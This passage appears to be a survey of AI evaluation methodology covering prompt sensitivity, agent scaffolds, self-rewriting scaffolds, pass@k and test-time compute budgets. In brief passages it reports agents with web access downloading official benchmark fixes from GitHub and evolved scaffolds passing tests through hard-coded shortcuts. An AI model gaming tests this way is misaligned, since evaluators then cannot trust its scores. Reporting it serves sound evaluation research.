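In early measurements, changes in spacing, capitals and separators moved some open models' scores by up to 76 points, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025). Apollo Research cites a smaller effect found by Anthropic, where relabelling options from (A) to (1) could change accuracy by about 5 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews research in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, were 45 points apart.

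Some of this sensitivity came from how answers were graded. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) found that rigid scoring rules had marked many correct answers wrong, and that scores and rankings became much more stable when a language model judged the answers. More capable models also seem less sensitive to format. An earlier comparison, summarised in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), found that GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still affected by it.

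Recent results are less reassuring about rewording a question than about changing its punctuation. Across eight models and three benchmarks, *The Wording Effect* (2026) measured an average span of 74.7 points between different valid phrasings of the same problems. A span grows as testers try more phrasings, so this one is larger than the error to expect from one sensible prompt. The result is still a reason not to rely on a single wording, particularly because the models lost more correct answers than they gained when the problems were rephrased.

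*AlienBench* (2026) asks models, including two of the newest, to invent an alien creature and scores how far the creature departs from familiar life. Across six wordings of the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 3.80 and 6.57, and GPT-6 Astra scored between 2.13 and 5.07. Opus 5.5 led on four of the wordings and Astra on the other two. Some of this variation is probably noise, because each new wording had only ten responses. One of the two prompts on which Astra led also stated that the creature had "evolved", which arguably changes the task. Inventing a creature also has no right answer, so novelty scores may depend more on wording than mathematics scores do.

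More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested how models' grades of recorded task attempts changed when it reworded the instruction each attempt was meant to follow. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1's grades more consistent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's less consistent. Within model families, larger models tended to be more sensitive to the rewording.

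These studies use different tasks and measures, so they can't establish a trend. Trivial formatting probably matters less than it did in 2023, at least when the grader is flexible. Phrasing, the requested output and the available tools still matter, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in its review of OpenAI's models.

An evaluator can measure the problem by running several prompts. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses five for its reasoning questions: a plain request, the instruction moved ahead of the question, three worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and no instruction at all. For a ceiling test, the evaluator picks the prompt that scores best on the development set. For a comparison, the evaluator should publish both the average and the spread across prompts.

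Question format can matter more than the scaffold. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 runs. A simple tool loop lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, as did a second copy of the model acting as a critic. A "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points. Most of those calls did not include the answer options, so the scaffold turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones partway through.

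A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the scaffold from that of the question format. It used 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, with a scaffold that passed along the whole question. With the format fixed, the scaffold made almost no difference. On multiple choice, the models gave 772 acceptable answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. Changing the format moved most of the safety scores by 5 to 20 points.

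These averages hide large differences between models. On questions that tempt a model to agree with the user's opinion, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The study measured safety, mostly with questions a model could answer without tools, so its small scaffold effects don't carry over to capability tests in which an agent has to run code or search for information. The follow-up included one capability test, the general-knowledge exam MMLU. The models scored 85.4% with answer options and 76.2% without them, but a program graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the open-ended ones, so part of that gap may come from the grading.

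## Building better scaffolds and tools

Unlike rewording a prompt or fixing a bug, building a new scaffold changes the agent's basic procedure by altering how many model calls go into each action, what information each call receives and which tools it can use. Evaluators add structure to prevent particular failures, but each addition uses more tokens, takes more time or makes the agent less flexible.

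### The main designs

The simplest design is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model reasons about the task, takes one action, reads the result and repeats, as in the Cybench loop described earlier. Working in small steps lets the model check a guess against a real file or web page instead of answering from memory. But nothing in the loop makes it plan beyond its next action, so it may drift off task or repeat itself. Most scaffolds also resend the growing history at every step, so long runs get steadily more expensive.

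In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a complete plan without using any tools. A fresh session of the same model then receives the plan and carries it out. This should stop the agent from losing sight of the goal halfway through. But the model plans before it has seen anything, so a wrong guess about what a file contains can spoil all the later steps.

In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, the planner breaks the task into subtasks, the actor works on them with tools, and the rater reviews the progress and either accepts it or asks for a revision. One model can play all three roles under different prompts. The rater is meant to catch mistakes before the actor builds on them, but every review takes another model call, and the rater can reject good work or approve bad work.

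METR's Triframe scaffold checks each action before executing it. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare them. The scaffold then executes only the highest-rated proposal. This guards against a single careless command, which matters most when the agent can't undo it, but each step takes many model calls.

Commercial coding agents are closer to ReAct. According to METR, OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated file-editing tool. Anthropic's Claude Code also has one main loop, but it can start subagents, which are separate sessions that search the code or plan the next steps. Both use long prompts that, among other things, tell the model to keep a to-do list during long tasks.

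Claude Code also compacts its history, replacing older parts of a long conversation with a summary. This keeps the run within the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. The long prompts also add many tokens to every step. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode, an open-source competitor, and 800 for mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line.

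Well-chosen tools can make a complicated agent loop unnecessary. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a plain ReAct agent with tools fitted to each model family matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons, allowing for statistical error. No single set of tools worked best for every model. Some tools raise scores by giving agents access to the answer. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They discarded those runs and blocked web access.

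### What controlled comparisons found

Measuring a scaffold's effect requires changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compares three scaffolds (ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor) on five models. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from Level 2, three times each. On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56% with ReAct.

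That figure leaves out runs that crashed because of a software defect. Anthropic's servers sometimes returned a web-page error code that the company's published software library couldn't read, and the request failed. The crashes mostly affected the two structured scaffolds, and about 18% of Opus's planner-actor-rater runs on Level 2 never finished. Counting the crashed runs as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points.

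Calculating the gap as 28 points treats the lost runs as if they would have succeeded as often as the finished ones, while calculating it as 14 points treats them all as failures. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, but assuming they would have matched the finished runs may be too generous, since a run that fetches many web pages is more likely both to crash and to involve a hard question. A third analysis included only the questions that every combination had completed at least once, and its gaps were close to the smaller figures.

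The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct agent had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two both had web search and an editor. Those two helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so web search may account for much of the gap that looks like a benefit of planning or rating. Starace ran all the models with reasoning mode off, partly to control costs. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do much of the planning and checking that these scaffolds impose, so the gap could be smaller with reasoning on.

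The structured scaffolds used fewer tool calls and less time than ReAct. Averaged over the five models on Level 2, ReAct made 22 tool calls and took 151 seconds per attempt, against 8.8 calls and 115 seconds for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 calls and 93 seconds for planner-then-executor. After at least one tool error, the agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The browser may also explain part of the gap in tool calls, because reading the web page by page takes more calls than searching it.

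Starace predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions that involve reading files. The data supported this in one of ten combinations of model and level, and that support disappeared when he excluded the crashed runs. With only 16 file-reading questions, the test could not have detected a modest benefit.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found smaller differences in accuracy but very large ones in token use. They tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, running each combination once on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench.

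| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For a given model, the pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points, and with 50 tasks even the 8-point gap is barely distinguishable from chance. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose but took only slightly more turns, so the difference comes from using more tokens per turn.

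The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose reports one total, while the totals for the other two explicitly include text that the scaffold resends from earlier turns. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn across all its runs with Qwen, which hardly seems enough for the instructions and the task, let alone the history. Vats and Golev list token accounting as a possible cause. Their counts of solved tasks also differ by one or two between parts of the paper. Even so, the scaffold clearly affected how the agents failed. Only OpenHands-SDK had runs that ended with a plausible but wrong solution, six with Qwen and eight with MiniMax.

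In February 2026, METR tested whether its own general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, were limiting models' performance by comparing them with two commercial products, Claude Code and Codex. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and with Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 with Triframe and with Codex. METR then resampled its data many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second favored Triframe.

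METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. METR found other problems in the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although the test had no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last item of a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. Most users of both products check the agent's work and can correct such mistakes, so a test without a user may understate the products' value. METR also noted that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, might have used the Codex scaffold better.

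Liu and Han measured how much a score changes when the evaluator reruns a test unchanged, which none of the results above show. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A plain rerun reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also reversed 13%, while switching models reversed 26%. Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

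The reruns show how easily an evaluator could mistake noise for an effect. In the first run on 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant difference within that run. When the two runs were combined, no pair of scaffolds differed significantly. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

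They did find real effects for particular pairings of scaffold and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard ones. Costs also depended on the pairing. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, which is still far below the 40-fold difference on Terminal-Bench Pro.

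Two other analyses of coding agents also found that the model usually matters more than the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which compares three scaffolds, differences between tasks account for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) predicts scores in a collection of Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs. Predictions based on the average of the same model's other runs were off by 4.9 points, and taking the scaffold into account as well reduced the error only to 4.1.

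### Why the results disagree

Other comparisons show much larger effects. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a MiniMax model scored 18 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 with OpenCode than with a scaffold called DeepAgents, averaged over four runs. On *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests building and editing websites, switching scaffolds changed the score by about 8 points for one model and 10.5 for another. Scores on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2 vary even more. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists entries for Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0% with Claude Code to 81.8% with a scaffold called ForgeCode, though the researchers could not reproduce the top score from ForgeCode's public code.

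Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A command line is enough to repair a program, because the agent mainly has to read files, edit them and run tests. A GAIA question may require browsing the web, opening a spreadsheet and combining information from both, so the choice of tools matters more.

The quality of the baseline matters too. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who compared a new scaffold against the first version would credit it with a large gain that came from completing the connection. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B seems to have a similar cause. The scaffold did not continue responses that hit the output limit, which ended 34 of its runs, and 33 of those runs failed. On the tasks where this had happened, successful attempts rose from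 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit. This suggests that truncation caused some of the failures, though the difference could be chance. By METR's definition this looks like a spurious failure, and an evaluator should fix it before judging either the model or the scaffold.

Leaderboard entries add another complication, because teams often tune a scaffold on the same public tasks used to rank it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that the gaps between scaffolds running the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were much larger than the reported statistical error. It links these gaps to choices such as how the scaffold presents context, runs commands, recovers from errors and decides to stop. But the teams changed many things at once, so the comparison can't show which choice caused a gain.

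A model may have learned to work in one particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) distinguishes between how a new interface changes the best possible score and how it changes the current model's ability to use it. In one experiment with simple web tasks, the researchers let an agent send several clicks at once. This slightly raised the best possible score, but the model did worse because it had learned to click one step at a time. After further training with the new interface, it beat its original score, so if the researchers had compared the scaffolds without retraining the model, they would have rejected the better one.

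METR's results partly fit this pattern. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. An evaluator running a ceiling test should therefore try at least two scaffolds on the development set, one simple and one that the developer built for the model, and rerun the simple one to see how much the score varies by chance.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

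People often expect a capable model to gain less from a scaffold that plans and checks its work, because the model can do both itself. Starace predicted this before collecting his data. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. The first two columns of figures exclude runs affected by the software defect.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, crashed runs counted as wrong |
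|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On Level 1, the gap shrinks from Haiku, the smallest Anthropic model tested, to Opus, the largest. On Level 2, Opus has the largest gap in the study, or the third largest if crashed runs count as wrong. GPT-5.5 has a small gap on both levels. The planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so model family predicted the benefit better than model strength did.

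The choice of scaffold may have mattered more on Level 2 because Opus 4.7 had more room to improve there. With ReAct, it already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions correctly, compared with 56% on Level 2. If so, scaffolds will seem to stop mattering whenever a benchmark becomes easy, until a harder one replaces it.

Coding tests better support the original prediction. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 still came within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. The same happened when they removed the command line, and when they used a release from a year earlier. They also cite a study in which better context management nearly doubled the score of a small model that could take in only 20,000 tokens at once. A strong model can evidently do without some aids that a weak one needs. But the elicitation gap may not close, because people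 also give stronger models harder tasks, which may require aids that nobody has built yet.

### Letting a model rewrite the scaffold

Building a scaffold by hand means reading failed runs, guessing why they failed, changing the code and testing again. Since 2025, researchers have used models to do much of this work. It changes the scaffold's code but not the weights of the model the scaffold runs.

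Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a single coding agent that had two tools, a command line and a basic file editor. The system then repeated a cycle 80 times:

1. It picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent read the logs of its own test runs and proposed a new feature.
3. The parent added the feature to its own code, producing a new agent.
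4. The new agent took a short coding test, and a longer one if it did well.
5. If the new agent could still edit code, the system added it to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In a search where coding agents modified their own scaffolds, the score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score with o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves an editor that could view selected lines and replace exact pieces of text. They also added repeated attempts and a separate model call to choose the best solution. Keeping weaker agents in the search helped, because the path to the best agent passed through two versions that scored below their parents. The SWE-bench search took about two weeks.

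The improvements transferred to some extent to another model and another benchmark. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search. But the search began from a very weak agent. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot, so the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly caught up with what people could already build by hand. Some of the gain also came from making several attempts per task, which uses more computing power with any scaffold.

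Later systems gave the model more information and got results faster. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues gave Claude Code access to the code, scores and complete logs of every earlier scaffold. These records were usually too long for its context window, so it looked up selected files before proposing the next scaffold. A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds and took a few hours. When Claude Code saw only code and scores, the median scaffold reached 34.6% on a set of text-classification tasks. Adding written summaries brought this to 34.9%, while access to the full logs brought it to 50.0%.

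On separate test questions, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human-designed scaffold. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues searched for a better way to look up similar solved problems. The method they found raised accuracy on 200 new olympiad-level questions by an average of 4.7 points across five models, though ordinary keyword search already provided most of that gain. On Terminal-Bench 2, Meta-Harness reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the hand-built scaffolds it started from. Because the search and the scoring used the same 89 tasks, this small gain could easily disappear on new ones.

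Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested that possibility with another search method, AHE. They used it to revise a scaffold on 45 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and scored it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions. They also compared the method with sampling five solutions and keeping one. When the test results were available to guide the choice, sampling reached 82.0% and the evolved scaffold 69.7%. Without those results, sampling reached 72.3% and the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below its starting score of 68.2%.

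In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran two extra tests to investigate where such gains come from. One gives the original scaffold as much computing power as the evolved one uses. The other disables any shortcuts that reviewers find in the evolved scaffold. Suppose evolution raises a score from 40% to 70%, extra computing power alone would have raised it to 45%, and the evolved scaffold scores 55% without its shortcuts. Then 5 points of the gain come from computing power and 15 from overfitting, meaning that the scaffold has adapted to quirks of the test. The remaining 10 points may come from real improvement or from shortcuts the reviewers missed.

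In the 21 experiments with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. One search on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, produced a 503-line program that solved every training task. The program contained a list of likely places for 47 objects and never called the language model. More of the gain on SWE-bench could have been real improvement, but even a large share left unexplained by overfitting and extra computing was weak evidence of that. For two of the models, the reviewers found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computing, yet the evolved scaffold did worse than the original on new tasks.

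Mixing different kinds of tasks makes such shortcuts harder to exploit. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started from a 49-line scaffold and had the same model both solve the tasks and rewrite the code. Each round used new tasks from five benchmarks, in areas including software, office documents and banking. On separate tasks from those benchmarks, the evolved scaffolds beat the original by 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Of two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained only 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting score. Since each model wrote its own scaffold, the weaker ones may have been worse at writing scaffolds, at using them, or both.

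With the two stronger models, the evolved scaffolds performed about as well as Claude Code and Codex, which implies that these commercial products were only about 5 points better on average than a 49-line program with one tool. On five benchmarks not used in the search, GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved scaffold beat the original by an average of about 12.5 points, but most of that gain came from a single web research test.

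An evolved scaffold can also help a different model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved a scaffold with GPT-5.4, then used it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score on new tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold evolved on three system-optimisation tasks helped with similar tasks and with another model, but did not clearly help with unrelated kinds of work.

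Whether a scaffold transfers to other tasks matters little to someone who has only one problem to solve. Wang and colleagues found the largest gains when they let the agent revise its scaffold separately for each task in long games that gave constant feedback. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools as it played. An attacker with a single target and a private copy of it to practise on is in much the same position. A ceiling test for that attacker should include this kind of search, even if the resulting scaffold is useless for anything else.

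## Allowing more tokens and more attempts

An evaluator can often raise a score by letting the agent work longer on each task or attempt it more often, without changing the prompt or the scaffold. Both methods use more test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task, which evaluators usually measure in tokens. The totals in the studies below include both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes. Because the scaffold keeps resending the history, a run of 10 million tokens contains far fewer than 10 million new tokens.

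### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them in series or in parallel. With serial compute, one agent uses all the tokens in a single trajectory, so it can try an idea, find out why it failed and build on what it learned. With parallel compute, ten agents each start from scratch with a million tokens. They share no information, so several may make the same mistake, but a bad early decision spoils only one run.

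Long runs depend on compaction to keep the history within the context window. Many also allow resubmission, which lets the agent hand in an answer, keep working and hand in another. The scaffold may only acknowledge each answer, or it may give oracle feedback, telling the agent whether the answer was correct. Parallel runs need neither compaction nor resubmission, but each can produce a different answer, and somebody has to choose one.

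### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure for parallel attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^k.

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, and has only *n* runs of which *c* succeeded. It is tempting to put *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. They use a different estimator:

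pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs that all failed, so the fraction is the share of possible groups that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 92%. The shortcut gives 83%. It is too low on average because it treats each run as if it were put back after being drawn, which lets one failure be counted several times in the same group.

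The pass@k estimator requires at least *k* runs, so ten runs aren't enough to calculate pass@100. If every run fails, the estimate is zero for every *k*, but the agent may still be able to do the task. An agent with a 10% chance of success per attempt will fail five times in a row 59% of the time.

An average score can't be converted into pass@k either, because the answer depends on how success is spread over the tasks. Both of the invented benchmarks below have an average success rate of 10%:

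| Invented benchmark | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% |
| Half the tasks have a 20% chance, half have none | 10% | 45% |

In the first case, the chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, for every task. In the second, ten attempts solve 89% of the possible tasks and none of the others, for an average of 45% across all tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore recommends computing the estimate for each task and then averaging. It also warns against counting repeated runs as extra tasks, since a hundred runs of the same 20 tasks don't show how the model would do on a 21st.

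Repeated runs are useful even to an evaluator who cares only about single attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers too often report pass@1 from one run per task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, runs each task eight times to calculate three figures. The headline figure is the success rate on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight indicates a ceiling, and the chance of success in all eight measures consistency.

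The best settings can change with the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. For one small model, the best temperature was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes the settings for single attempts and then runs the model many times will probably underestimate pass@k.

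### Choosing which answer to submit

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of *k* samples is correct. Chen and colleagues compare this to having an "oracle" that already knows the tests pick the best sample. Their Codex-S model solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt, and produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of them with 100 attempts. Most of that gain disappeared when they chose a program without running the tests. Submitting the one to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token gave a score of 44.5%.

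A much cheaper check than the full tests can recover most of the gain from extra attempts. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five low-cost models each write three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 sets. At least one program was correct in 457 sets. When the model that wrote the programs read all three and picked one, its choice was correct in 376 sets. Picking the program that passed the most of the worked examples published with each problem gave a correct choice in 453 sets and cost less, even though the model had also been allowed to run those examples.

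Much of the model judge's loss came from cases where it returned no usable choice and the scaffold submitted nothing, which happened often. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total from 376 to 437. The judge's version originally scored 8.6 points below a single attempt, so an evaluator who saw only the original scores might have concluded that extra attempts hurt these models at programming.

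For mathematics problems, which have no examples to run, Yang and colleagues compared a majority vote over three answers with the model's own choice, using the same fallback. Voting took less compute and was right for 182 of 292 sets of answers. The model's choice was right for 186, a difference that could easily be chance.

In a long run, an agent can also find a correct answer but submit a wrong one. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that produced a correct proof, then submitted a flawed revision of it. The score is the same as if the agent had never found a proof, so evaluators have to read the intermediate work to tell whether to improve the search or the final choice.

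### AISI's study of larger budgets

In June 2026, AISI published its main study of test-time compute, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The study tested three generations of Anthropic's models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six used the same simple ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam without its multiple-choice questions, and the hard subset of HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors.

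Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. Without feedback, the agent received only confirmation that the scaffold had saved its answer. With oracle feedback, it received word of whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Agents could submit up to 999 times. To stop loops, a second model ended a run when it judged three or more consecutive submissions equivalent. Compaction began when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens.

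The study also reused AISI's data from two cybersecurity tests, which always gave oracle feedback. In one, ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with up to 100 million tokens. Both tests also used five runs per task.

The results are capability curves, which plot the score against the compute allowed. For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first gave a correct answer. The curve's value at 1 million tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, though an agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently. METR (2026) also treats ability as a curve of score against expenditure.

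The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical budget in published evaluations and the largest budget in the study. Where the typical budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
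| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, with a spread almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points was measured on 12 public problems, so it amounts to less than one and a half problems. Some of those problems may have been in the newer models' training data.

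All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at the token limit. Scores rose only 1.3 points between 7.3 and 10 million tokens, but that is a short step, and the rate is equivalent to about 9 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The same calculation for SWE-Bench Pro gives about 1 point. HealthBench scores were flat for every model well within its usual budget, at least with this scaffold and grader.

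### Why AISI also reports a 25% gain on software

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper's gains are smaller, at 0.3 and 1.3 points, because it starts from the top of the typical range for each benchmark, at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, while 1 million is near the bottom. Most of the improvement happens within that range. It is unclear whether the 25% is in percentage points or relative to the score at 1 million.

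The relevant figure depends on the cap an evaluator would otherwise have used. Public evaluations of the two benchmarks rarely state a token limit, so McFadyen and colleagues converted limits on time or turns into tokens. The 7.3 million tokens for Terminal-Bench correspond to a 3.3-hour time limit, but the median limit is 15 minutes. Most tasks on the public leaderboard therefore stop much earlier, and the paper's 1.3-point gain probably understates what a larger budget would add for them.

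Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks the researchers analysed this way, including the capture-the-flag set. They also solved tasks within reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens on only four of the six. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test. A comparison at one low budget can miss much of the difference between generations, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets.

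### What repeated submissions add

Letting agents submit again raised success rates on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the best one, the rate rose by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers converted HealthBench scores to pass or fail for this comparison.

Allowing resubmission raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by 14 points. Raising the token budget above 16 million added almost nothing, because the useful resubmissions came early. Three or four submissions were enough to get 90% of the gain. A test that allows only one submission would not show the gain from resubmission at any token budget.

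Oracle feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. The agents had no tools on that benchmark, so a message that the answer was wrong was probably the only new evidence they received. The benefit was smaller but still statistically significant on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without it. Feedback had no significant effect on whether agents eventually succeeded on the other three benchmarks.

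The condition without feedback was still generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent didn't know which one. In a secondary analysis, McFadyen and colleagues scored these runs by the first or the last submission alone, which they consider closer to real use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

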